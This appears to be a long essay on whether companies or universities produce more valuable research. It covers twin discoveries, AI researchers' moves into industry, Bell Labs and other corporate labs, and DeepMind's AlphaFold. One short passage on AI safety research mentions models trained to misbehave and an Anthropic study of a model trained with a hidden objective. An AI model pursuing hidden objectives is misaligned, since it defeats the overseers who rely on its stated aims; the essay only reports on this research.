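These findings weaken Nelson's worry about patents on basic biology, at least for the average human gene. A single very broad patent, like the one on stem-cell antibodies, could still do harm. But abolishing patents on basic biology has risks too. Celera turned to restrictive contracts after largely failing to get patents. Sampat and Williams warn that other companies may do the same, or rely on secrecy, now that the US Supreme Court has ruled some gene patents invalid.

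The harm came from Celera's terms of access. If Celera had posted its data every day, as the public laboratories did, research on its genes would probably not have suffered. A university that restricted its data in the same way might have done as much damage.

### Discoveries that only one side would make

Only 39 of the 578 simultaneous discoveries in Bikard's full collection, about 7%, involved both a company and a university. Most of the 39 are in the life sciences, all were prominent enough to be cited repeatedly in leading journals, and in every case a company had thought the question worth studying. They provide little evidence about engineering or computing, or about science with no obvious commercial use.

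A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that twin discoveries are the ones for which it matters least who did the research. If Rockefeller's scientists had never studied those mice, the world would have learned about the mutation from Millennium at about the same time. Because the other team was also working on it, each team brought the discovery forward by a few months at most, and gave other scientists a second paper to check the first against.

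The case for public funding depends mostly on research that no company would start, such as the studies of frog skin that led to oral rehydration therapy. Much of the case for companies depends on work that few universities would take on, such as developing a drug and paying for large trials. Neither kind of work can lead to the same discovery in both a company and a university, so comparing such discoveries leaves out both kinds. The genome comparison has a similar gap. Celera entered eight years after the public project began, so the comparison shows how a company and a public project handled the same data, but not whether any company would have tried to sequence the genome if the government had never started.

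## What AI researchers produce in companies and in universities

Twin discoveries answer the same question, so comparing them can't show what happens when an employer changes which questions people study. Economists can see what changes with the employer by following individual AI scientists, since some work for a company and a university at the same time and many others move from one to the other.

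### Who makes the models and who writes the papers

Companies build almost all of the best-known AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6%), universities made one, companies and universities jointly made five, and other organisations made two.

The count relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. The list favours organisations that can afford to train large models, and it leaves out research that isn't a model, such as a better training method, a new dataset or a test that exposes a model's mistakes. If a company's model uses a method from a university, only the company appears in the count.

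The split is nearly the reverse for papers. Of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' employers are known, universities wrote 68.1% and companies wrote 11.5%. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out some papers that companies wrote with other organisations. Companies may also be withholding more of their best work. Of the 95 notable models, 80 were released without their training code.

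MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of a 2023 article in Science, lists three things that AI research needs and companies increasingly dominate: computing power, large datasets and skilled people. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) studied the third. They matched people who had published AI papers to employment records at the US Census Bureau, which let them track 42,000 researchers even after they stopped publishing.

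The share of these researchers working in industry, which here means any employer outside higher education, rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. On the 2019 figures, a researcher in industry wrote a little over a fifth as many papers as one in a university. This doesn't show that industry makes people publish less, because people who dislike writing papers may be more likely to take jobs there.

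### The same researcher in two jobs

At the top AI conferences, papers with company involvement average 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for other papers. Yue tried to measure how much of that gap comes from companies hiring scientists whose work would attract citations anywhere.

Yue found 3,965 researchers who had listed both a company and a university as affiliations on the same paper. One was Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who also led research at Facebook. In 2018 she worked with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and with university colleagues on adapting cancer treatment in mice and controlling a smart wheelchair. He compared the citations of papers like these, by the same person in the same year, and allowed for differences between universities and in the co-authors' experience.

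Papers with company involvement had 12% to 44% more citations, after adjusting for citation habits in each field. The companies' hiring therefore accounts for most of the threefold gap at the conferences. The range is wide because a few papers have enormous numbers of citations, and Yue's statistical methods weight those papers differently. The 12% figure better describes a typical paper, and the 44% figure better describes the average, which the most-cited papers pull up.

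Yue calls the result a conditional correlation because researchers may take their most promising ideas to the company. He argues that they would do so mainly because the company has the resources to carry those ideas out, which is the effect he is trying to measure. The gain was still about 11% when he looked only at papers written with at least one earlier co-author. Those teams are less likely to have formed around a single promising idea.

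A company's name may also account for some of it. Bikard found that inventors favoured the company's paper even when a university had reported the same discovery, and AI researchers may do the same.

### More resources, fewer topics

Yue thinks the extra citations arise because the companies' resources outweigh the harm from a narrower choice of projects. In his model, each project has a value to science, S, and a value to the company, F. A university researcher picks the project with the highest S. A company researcher picks the one with the highest F, but the company's resources multiply the project's scientific value by R.

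Suppose a researcher has two ideas and R is 1.5:

| Project | Value to science (S) | Value to the company (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting cancer treatment | 10 | 2 |
| Shrinking a language model to fit on a phone | 8 | 9 |

In a university she works on cancer and produces work worth 10 to science. In a company she works on the phone model, which is worth 8, and the company's resources multiply that by 1.5 to give 12, so science gains even though she dropped the better idea. If the phone model were worth only 4, she would produce 6 at the company and science would lose. If it were worth 12, she would choose it in either place, and the company's resources would raise the result from 12 to 18.

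Company involvement should therefore help most with the papers that matter most to science, since these include the ones where the company's goals match scientific goals. Yue's data fit this prediction. Company involvement raised citations by about 7% near the bottom of the citation range and 16% near the top, and it made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most-cited 5%. The gain was also larger at companies that published more research, which Yue uses as a sign of their resources. That test is less convincing because companies that publish a lot also tend to be famous.

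The drawback is in the choice of subject. When companies were involved, the same researchers were about half as likely to publish in medicine and about a quarter as likely to publish in biochemistry. The model predicts this, because most of the companies sell software, electronics or telecommunications. A drug company might push its researchers toward medicine and biochemistry.

One of Yue's examples is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell University published the idea in 2006. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google used the company's speech and image data to show that it worked for neural networks at scale. Google had a commercial interest in the technique because smaller models can run on phones. The 2015 paper had more than 14,000 citations by 2023. Supporters of company research and supporters of publicly funded research can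 both claim distillation as a success, as they can with Ozempic.

Yue's citation data end with papers from 2017, before companies began spending heavily on large language models. The gap in resources has since grown, which might make the benefit larger, but companies also disclose less about their leading models.

### What changes when researchers leave

Most researchers who join a company don't keep a university post, and the pay helps explain why they go. In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of pay earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in a university. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, adjusted for inflation. Akcigit and colleagues also found that academics who left for industry earned 63% more than those who only changed universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

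In Aghion and colleagues' theory, if companies pay a premium of 63%, universities can take on earlier stages of research than companies when academics would choose the practical approach more than about 61% of the time. At a premium of 25%, the threshold is 80%. AI pay therefore strengthens the case for leaving early research in universities, provided that scientists are equally productive in both places. They may not be, since companies may pay more partly because researchers can achieve more with the companies' computers.

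Two studies measure how research changes after such a move. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared computer scientists who joined one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track university jobs, which can become permanent.

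| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the move | 3 years | 5 years |
| All papers | About 65% fewer | 57% fewer |
| AI papers | Not separated | 46% fewer |
| Other computer science papers | Not separated | 65% fewer |
| Patents | 530% more | Not measured |

The 530% increase is from a low base, because few academics patent anything. Researchers who moved became only six percentage points more likely to obtain a patent in a given year, and 30 points less likely to publish a paper.

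Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because of these moves, and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. They warn that the estimates are uncertain because researchers who joined the big companies had been publishing more and more beforehand, especially in AI. The estimates are too high if the researchers did this to get hired, because their output would have dropped anyway, and too low if their output would have kept rising.

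The estimate also counts everyone who joined a big company as someone who could have taken a tenure-track job, but universities have a limited number of these jobs. Had the leavers stayed, some would have taken posts from other people who also publish, so the net loss would be smaller than 1,050.

Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether publishing helps researchers get these company jobs. They used ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' scores even for rejected papers. Acceptance at such conferences involves a lot of luck. When another one, NeurIPS, had some papers judged twice in 2014, 60% of the papers accepted in the first review were rejected in the second. The study compared first-time ICLR authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received comparable scores but were rejected.

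Getting into a conference raised a researcher's chance of joining one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their PhD). So the companies use public conferences to find researchers, who publish less after they join.

### Whether fewer papers means less social value

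Five years after joining a big company, researchers were about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any paper that others cited. Compared with those who joined universities, they became more likely to write a paper in the most-cited tenth in AI, but less likely to do so in other areas of computer science. The public therefore seems to lose many ordinary AI papers, gain a few influential ones, and lose both kinds in the rest of computer science.

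The loss may be small if most of the lost papers would have had few readers. The researcher may also be doing something more useful with her time. Suppose she stops writing three papers a year and makes a translation service slightly better for millions of people. She would publish less and might not patent more, but society could easily be better off. If she instead spent the year helping her employer take advertising from a rival, her publication and patent records would look the same, but almost nobody except her employer would benefit.

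Patents are no better as a measure of benefit to users. Some of the 530% difference probably arises because companies have more reason than universities to patent the same kind of work. A patent also doesn't show whether the invention reached a product, or whether the product was any good.

Citations also don't measure whether research helps people. However many citations the paper on the smart wheelchair has, they don't show whether the wheelchair has helped people who can't steer an ordinary one. None of these studies tracks whether the research reached users.

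Papers do matter when other people need the details. Research on Celera's genes suffered because scientists couldn't freely share the data, and an AI result that stays inside a company is even less accessible. Universities can also lose something that paper counts don't measure when researchers leave. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found that students started fewer companies after technology firms hired away their AI professors.

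### New ideas and neglected methods

If companies narrow the choice of topics, their research might also be less original. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, using 17,783 papers and 25,305 American patents about language processing from 2000 to 2022. Their software picked out the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures in each document and estimated how far apart each pair was in meaning. They counted the most distant tenth of pairs as novel and scored each document by the share of its pairs that were novel. A paper with five such items has ten pairs, so one novel pair gives it a score of 0.1.

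University papers averaged 0.101 for novelty and company papers 0.099, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as team size. University papers had 23% higher odds than company papers of being in the most novel tenth, although the evidence for this is weak. For patents, the odds were 45% higher for universities. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, probably because they have more data.

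The patent result may partly reflect selection, since universities patent relatively little and may choose their most unusual inventions. The measure also gives odd combinations high scores whether or not they work. Still, the result broadly agrees with a 2024 study by Lizhen Liang and colleagues, in which university teams produced more novel AI papers and company teams produced more influential ones. Mixed teams looked more like company teams, so collaboration may not combine the strengths of both.

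Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scientists were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work afterwards tended to be less novel and have less impact. This seems to contradict Yue, but the researchers Yue studied kept their university posts and could decide which projects to take to the company. Companies also tend to hire people who have just done their best work, so their later papers would often look worse even if they had never moved.

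There is better evidence that companies concentrate on fewer methods. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed AI papers posted online and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Company research was less varied than university research. It focused on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, and gave less attention to other methods, to health and to the effects of AI on society.

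That focus may have been a good bet, because deep learning is behind most of the progress in AI since then. But nobody knew that in advance, and if deep learning had stalled, the neglected methods would have been very valuable, as Aghion and colleagues' argument for academic freedom suggests. Citation counts don't measure the value of having an alternative that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Which safety questions companies take up

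Companies have commercial reasons to study some parts of AI safety. A chatbot that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests is easier to sell, so research on controlling a model's behaviour benefits the company as well as society. Research on other safety questions mostly benefits people outside the company.

In 2024 Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and identified three subjects on which the companies had published little or nothing and had weak incentives to do more. These were how groups of AI systems behave together, how to build systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Their doubts about model organisms now look less justified, because in 2025 Anthropic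 published a study of a model that it had trained to have a hidden objective.

Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found gaps in research on medical uses, misinformation and addictive features. A company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product is addictive, but it may study the question privately, and counts of published papers would miss that work.

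Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term safety research that companies might neglect. They are probably right about the incentives, but universities often lack the necessary access. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an online interface that lets outsiders send requests. University researchers can test how such a model behaves, but they usually can't examine the training that produced that behavior. Stanford HAI warns that missing training code makes companies' safety claims harder to check.

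## Case histories of Bell Labs and other corporate laboratories

Companies were hiring scientists away from universities long before AI. In 1928 the chemist Wallace Carothers left Harvard for DuPont, which offered him more research time and better equipment, and he later invented nylon there. Supporters of company research often point to laboratories like DuPont's. The histories of these laboratories also show in detail who paid for the work and how much of the benefit the owner kept.

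### Why companies began to do science

In 1885 the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department was convinced that it "never will pay commercially" to employ professional inventors. Big companies bought inventions from outsiders instead. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes how relying on outside inventions became harder as technology grew more complicated. In the 1910s DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because nobody at the company understood them well enough.

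AT&T, American Bell's successor, had similar trouble. In 1913 it bought the rights to an early vacuum tube that could detect radio signals, but the device was unreliable and even its inventor didn't understand how it worked. A scientist and a team of 25 spent two years improving it, and by 1915 AT&T was using the new tubes to amplify calls between New York and San Francisco. At General Electric, trial and error had failed to stop light bulbs from turning black inside. Irving Langmuir, a chemist with a German doctorate, worked out that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament. A better vacuum would not have helped, so he filled the bulb with inert gas.

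American universities could offer little help. From 1920 to 1925 they published only nine papers a year in the journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, less than a tenth of the total. Around 1930, the two universities that spent the most on research, Chicago and California, together spent about $4.9 million a year, compared with AT&T's $23.2 million in 1930.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, using data on 466 companies that patented between 1926 and 1940. They measured how far the United States lagged in each scientific field by the share of papers that came from Europe, and used patents to work out which fields each company needed. Companies whose patents cited scientific papers had an average of about 350 laboratory staff, compared with 23 at other companies. The companies that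 invested in science tended to rely on fields in which American universities were weak. They also tended to be large and to have few competitors. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that companies in concentrated industries published 3.5 times more research than those in competitive ones.

These are associations, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, because there was no random or near-random change in university science. But they don't fit well with the idea that companies do research mainly to absorb other people's. If that were so, we would expect the most company science where universities were strongest. The version published in 2025, also called *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, argues that company research made up for weak university research.

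Kealey could reasonably count this in his favour, since the companies did it with little government help. But only about 16 companies wrote three quarters of all the company papers. The companies also relied on discoveries from Europe, many of them made in government-funded German universities.

### Who paid for the transistor

AT&T's Bell Labs, founded in 1925, became the most famous company laboratory. It employed 6,000 people in 1950 and 15,000 in 1965. Its scientists' most important invention was the transistor, a small device that switches or amplifies electric current. Before they built the first one in 1947, radios and computers used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out.

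AT&T had almost no competition. It controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. Regulators limited the return it could earn and set prices to cover its costs. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) points out that AT&T therefore had little reason to cut research. From 1966 to 1982 the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) spent 2% to 3% of its revenue on R&D. Most of that money ultimately came from telephone customers, who couldn't take their business elsewhere, so although it counts as private funding, it worked rather like a small tax on phone calls.

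The steady income also let managers wait a long time for results. When they set up the laboratory, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so they planned research in many, including magnetism, chemistry and physiology. As Nelson argued in 1959, a company with so many activities had a good chance of using whatever the research found.

Developing the transistor required people from several fields. Physicists worked on the theory, while chemists and metallurgists learned to make suitable crystals. A Bell metallurgist later found a way to purify germanium until impurities made up as little as one part in ten billion. Groups at Purdue University and General Electric were also working on semiconductors, but Arora and colleagues argue that only Bell had the right mix of skills. Bell had acquired some of those skills through public money. During the war, a government-funded laboratory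 at MIT chose Western Electric to make radar parts, and the company's metallurgists learned to purify semiconductors while doing that work.

Bell's lead may have been short. In 1948 two physicists at a Westinghouse company in France independently built a similar device.

### How the transistor left the company

The US government sued AT&T in January 1949, aiming to separate it from Western Electric. While the case was still open, Bell offered to license the transistor to anyone who would pay a standard fee. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies came to a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 30 companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties.

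Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed Bell's transistor in 1953 and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired one of Bell's crystal experts. Jack Kilby, who took Bell's transistor course while working for another company, later co-invented the integrated circuit.

In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) measured the effect on later inventions by comparing 72 of Bell's transistor-related patents with patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the course, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 135% relative to the others. Companies that had attended responded especially strongly for their size, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the increase. Both the teaching and the licences therefore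 seem to have helped. Citations did not rise further when the licences became free in 1956, which suggests that the price mattered less than being able to get a licence at all.

It is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as unusual as the transistor. Nagler and colleagues got similar results when they compared citations to the same patents from different industries, but they can't say whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones.

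### The 1956 order

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, had lobbied hard to keep AT&T whole, and the government gave up on separating Western Electric from it. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications. More than half of the patents were mainly useful in other industries.

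Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 of these patents, all issued before the lawsuit, with about 70,000 similar patents from other owners. The two groups received citations at the same rate until 1954. The rates diverged in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known. Without the order, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies and inventors between 1955 and 1960. The order increased this by 0.020, or 17%.

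| Who cited Bell's patents | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +17% |
| Young, small companies and individual inventors | +32% |
| Older or larger companies | +6% |
| Four companies with earlier agreements to share patents | No measurable change |
| Makers of telecommunications equipment | No measurable change |

If Bell's technologies had simply become more popular in 1955, the four companies with earlier agreements would probably have cited them more too.

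Bell's own scientists built on the patents slightly less than before, but the gain elsewhere was larger. Bell Labs kept growing and shifted toward telecommunications, the only business AT&T was still allowed in. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, a figure that assumes nobody would have made any of them without the order. The estimated effect differs slightly between drafts. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also report a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but none within it.

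Free patents did little for invention in telecommunications because rivals still had almost no customers. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The monopoly that paid for Bell Labs also prevented some inventions by rivals, and lists of the laboratory's discoveries don't account for that loss.

### What Bell Labs' value owed to the government

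The 1956 order came too late to explain the spread of the transistor, since dozens of companies already had licences. The lawsuit may explain why Bell granted them. Commentators at the time thought Bell was trying to please the authorities, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, traced the start of the independent American chip industry to the suit.

Bell also had its own reasons to share. Some of its engineers expected other companies to improve the transistor in ways that Bell could use. It had licensed patents before, usually for 1% to 6% of sales, although the government accused it of refusing licences to competitors. The economist Richard Gilbert concludes in Competition Policy International (2019) that Bell might have licensed its patents without the decree, but that this "was not assured".

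An increase of 17% means that the order accounted for about 15% of other inventors' citations to the patents in those years, so most of the later work would have happened anyway. By the same rough calculation, more than half of the citations for the transistor were due to the 1952 licences and training. Both studies count citations, so they don't measure the effect of keeping AT&T out of computers and consumer electronics, where licensees never had to compete with the company that had taught them.

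A regulated monopoly paid for the transistor, but a good part of the invention's social value probably depended on the government pressing Bell to share it. According to Noahpinion's essay *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, Bell captured very little of the money that transistors eventually made.

### Xerox PARC and the computers Xerox didn't sell

Xerox also had a near-monopoly, in photocopiers, when it opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there built the laser printer, Ethernet (a way of connecting computers in an office), and a personal computer with windows and icons. Steve Jobs visited in 1979, and Apple used many of PARC's ideas in the Lisa and the Macintosh. Charles Simonyi, who had developed an easy-to-use word processor at PARC, moved to Microsoft and oversaw the creation of its Office programs.

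PARC had also borrowed ideas. In the 1960s a group at the Stanford Research Institute, funded by the Defense Department's research agency, had developed the mouse, hypertext and an early version of the graphical interface. PARC hired many of the group's researchers. Public money paid for much of the early work, PARC turned it into working machines, and other companies sold the machines to the public.

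Arora and colleagues illustrate the benefit to society with the combined market value of Apple and Microsoft, which exceeded $1.6 trillion when they wrote. This is a poor measure because it includes the value of everything else the two companies have done, and because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, not the benefits to users. Someone else might have developed the Stanford group's ideas if Xerox had not.

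PARC was not necessarily a bad investment for Xerox. For a time, the company earned back what it had spent on the laboratory through inventions close to its copier business, such as the laser printer. It did worst with inventions far from copiers. It even pushed researchers who left to start companies toward uses of their technology that were close to its existing products, which discouraged them from experimenting. If Xerox had managed PARC more tightly, it might have kept more of the profits but given society less.

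Like AT&T, Xerox had to license its patents after an antitrust case. The economist Robin Mamrak found that innovation increased afterwards, mainly because Japanese competitors began to develop smaller desktop copiers.

### The retreat at DuPont and IBM

In the 1960s DuPont's central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. In the 1990s its managers began to put more weight on business potential. Papers with a DuPont scientist as first author fell from about 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while patent applications roughly doubled. DuPont closed the central laboratory in January 2016, after pressure from an activist investor.

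IBM kept its laboratories but directed them toward products. From the 1990s to the 2000s it published 9% fewer papers a year and obtained more than twice as many patents. Two of its scientists won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for a microscope that can show individual atoms. A former head of research told Arora and colleagues that IBM had played down the discovery to investors because it feared its share price would fall.

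Other companies followed a similar course. Research, both basic and applied, fell from about 30% of company R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Its share fell mostly because spending on development grew from 1990 to 2010 while spending on research stayed roughly level. Company basic research has risen since 2012.

### Why companies did less science

One of several explanations Arora and colleagues give is that rivals began to use new findings much faster. Chester Carlson invented the copying process behind Xerox's machines in 1937, but few others took an interest, and Xerox was still able to patent a range of related techniques around the time of its first sales in 1950. When IBM scientists announced a new kind of superconductor in the 1980s, other laboratories made further important discoveries within weeks. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora,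 Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) found the same trend between 1980 and 2015, when rivals' citations to a company's science increased faster than the company's own.

Investors also pushed companies to concentrate on one line of business, which left them with fewer ways to use an unexpected result. At the same time, it became easier to get inventions elsewhere. The government had become more lenient about mergers, so a large company could buy a start-up instead of competing with it. Universities were producing more science and patenting more of it. In a survey covering 2007 to 2009, 49% of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from outside the company.

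Companies may have built laboratories because universities were weak, which would explain why they cut those laboratories back as universities improved. Drug companies don't fit this explanation. Federal spending on biomedical research grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015, faster than in other fields, yet drug companies published more science. Stronger drug patents and the need to convince regulators and doctors probably contributed. Public science therefore does not always replace company science. Many of these changes happened at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

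### What universities and start-ups did not replace

After large companies retreated from research, universities did more of it, start-ups turned it into inventions, and large companies developed and sold the products. Arora and colleagues think this arrangement has worked less well than people hoped. University scientists tend to work within one discipline and produce insights that still need a lot of work before anyone can use them. Start-ups often can't afford to do that work. Large laboratories could put many kinds of specialist on one practical problem and keep them there for years.

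When Merck was looking for a cholesterol drug in the 1970s, many of its researchers favoured one that lowered cholesterol in patients for reasons nobody understood. Merck's new head of research instead backed a group, recently hired from Washington University, that was trying to block a particular enzyme. In 1978 the group found that a common soil fungus made a compound that blocked it, which became the drug lovastatin. Merck had the academic knowledge, the means to run trials and a manager who could choose between the two projects.

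The evidence of a wider loss is weaker. American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 1.62% from 1970 to 2014, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the decline of company laboratories may be part of the reason. But by those dates, growth slowed before most of the laboratories shrank. Arora and colleagues also report that patents are about 11% more likely to cite a company paper than a university paper. Company science may be more useful, but Bikard's work on simultaneous discoveries suggests that inventors also pay more attention to a paper when it comes from a company.

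### Practical problems or freedom from pressure

People who admire Bell Labs disagree about why it succeeded. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked there, credits its connection to the market. He wrote that the connection was loose enough to allow long-term work but made the "wild goose chases" of research "less wild, more carefully targeted". On this view, a company laboratory can focus long-term research in a way that a university can't.

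Others think Bell Labs did well because AT&T protected its scientists from ordinary business pressures. If they are right, the lab's success is evidence for patient funding, which a government can also provide, and poor evidence for the profit motive.

Both explanations could be true. Arora and colleagues write that long-term research survives in a company only if managers protect it from short-term demands, but that managers then worry about paying for another PARC. Bell's history can't show which advantage mattered more, because its scientists had both.

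Profit clearly played some part. AT&T could use a better amplifier throughout its enormous network, and General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, after Edison's patents had expired and German inventors had produced rival lamps. But AT&T's customers could not switch to a competitor, so the usual argument for company research, that customers will leave a company that wastes its money, does not apply to AT&T.

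This also makes Bell Labs hard to copy. Noahpinion suggests creating a national electricity company with a regulated monopoly and requiring it to run a similar laboratory, but calls the idea wacky and very unlikely. Anyone who tried it would have to weigh the laboratory's discoveries against the harm monopolies do, as in the telephone equipment market.

Famous laboratories are also a biased sample, because people write histories of the ones that produced something remarkable. In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) classify American companies from 1945 to 1980 by the research they did. Only a small fraction worked at the scientific frontier, and these tended to have more market power and to benefit from government contracts. Most of the others used science that already existed.

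DuPont's managers concluded from even fewer cases, the successes of nylon and neoprene (a synthetic rubber), that fundamental research was the key to profits. They expanded it dramatically in the late 1940s, but their successors were cutting it back half a century later.

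## The case of DeepMind and other AI company labs

Like Bell Labs, DeepMind gets its money from a very profitable parent company that has faced little competition in its main business. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. But AT&T built Bell Labs to serve its telephone network, while DeepMind's founders started with the scientific goal of building machines with general intelligence and then looked for funding.

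### A start-up without a product

Demis Hassabis had designed video games and run a games company before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Shane Legg, who had written his thesis on machine intelligence. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked for charities and as a consultant. Venture investors funded its first few years.

DeepMind combined features of universities and start-ups. Many of its researchers had doctorates, they published their work, and nobody expected a product within a year or two. But managers chose a few ambitious targets, put large teams on them and moved people when priorities changed. This is difficult in university departments, where each professor runs a separate group and doctoral students need papers of their own.

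DeepMind could also ignore seniority. The chemist John Jumper began leading the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his PhD. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* as saying that Hassabis "took a real chance" on him. Few universities would have given someone so junior a team of that size.

### What Google paid and what it got

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, according to press reports, and then covered its losses for years. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million on sales of £826 million in 2020, but its customers were other parts of Alphabet, so the profit depended on the prices Alphabet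 set. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023.

Several of DeepMind's results went into Google's products. DeepMind reported in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Its speech generator, WaveNet, gave Google's voice assistant a more natural voice, and other systems improved arrival-time estimates in Google Maps and battery life on Android phones. Since the merger, the main product has been Gemini, the family of language models Google uses to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

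Nobody outside Alphabet can calculate the private return on this work, because the company doesn't publish what the improvements earned. The social return is just as hard to work out. Drivers pay nothing for a more accurate arrival estimate in Google Maps, so the benefit to them doesn't appear in anyone's sales. And Google would have built language models without DeepMind, since Google Brain was already doing so.

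### What went into AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a better case to study because the inputs and the results are mostly public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more.

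| Input | Who provided it | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Known structures | Experimenters, mostly with public money | About 130,000 different structures since the early 1970s |
| Amino acid sequences | Genome projects and public databases | Hundreds of millions |
| A test of success | CASP, a contest that academics run | Every two years since 1994 |
| Design and engineering | DeepMind | More than 30 authors on the main paper |
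| Computing for the final model | Google | 128 chip cores for about 11 days |

The known protein structures would cost about $13 billion to produce at $100,000 each. AlphaFold did not use all of them, because experimenters solved some after DeepMind had trained it. But the $13 billion does not include the value of a rule that, since the 1990s, has required researchers who want to publish a structure to put it in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive. Without that rule, DeepMind would have had far less data to train AlphaFold on.

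DeepMind's final training run took roughly 34,000 core-hours, which would have cost an outside customer about $34,000 at Google's prices at the time. That is a third of the cost of one experimental structure. Salaries and the many earlier versions must have cost far more, but DeepMind hasn't published what it spent on them. Still, many universities could have afforded the final run, so access to computers doesn't fully explain why a company succeeded first.

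DeepMind's scores in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, show how much it improved on earlier methods. Contestants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, and the organisers score each prediction out of 100. They treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. The winning team's average rarely passed 40 in contests up to 2016. DeepMind averaged nearly 60 in 2018 and, with AlphaFold 2, nearly 90 in 2020.

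The contest may also explain why a company took on protein folding. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, John Moult, a University of Maryland biologist who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind chose a problem where it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. In Aghion and colleagues' theory, companies do best once the useful approach is clear and focus matters more than freedom. After half a century of academic work, protein folding had a precise goal, a large dataset and an agreed test, but nobody knew which method would work.

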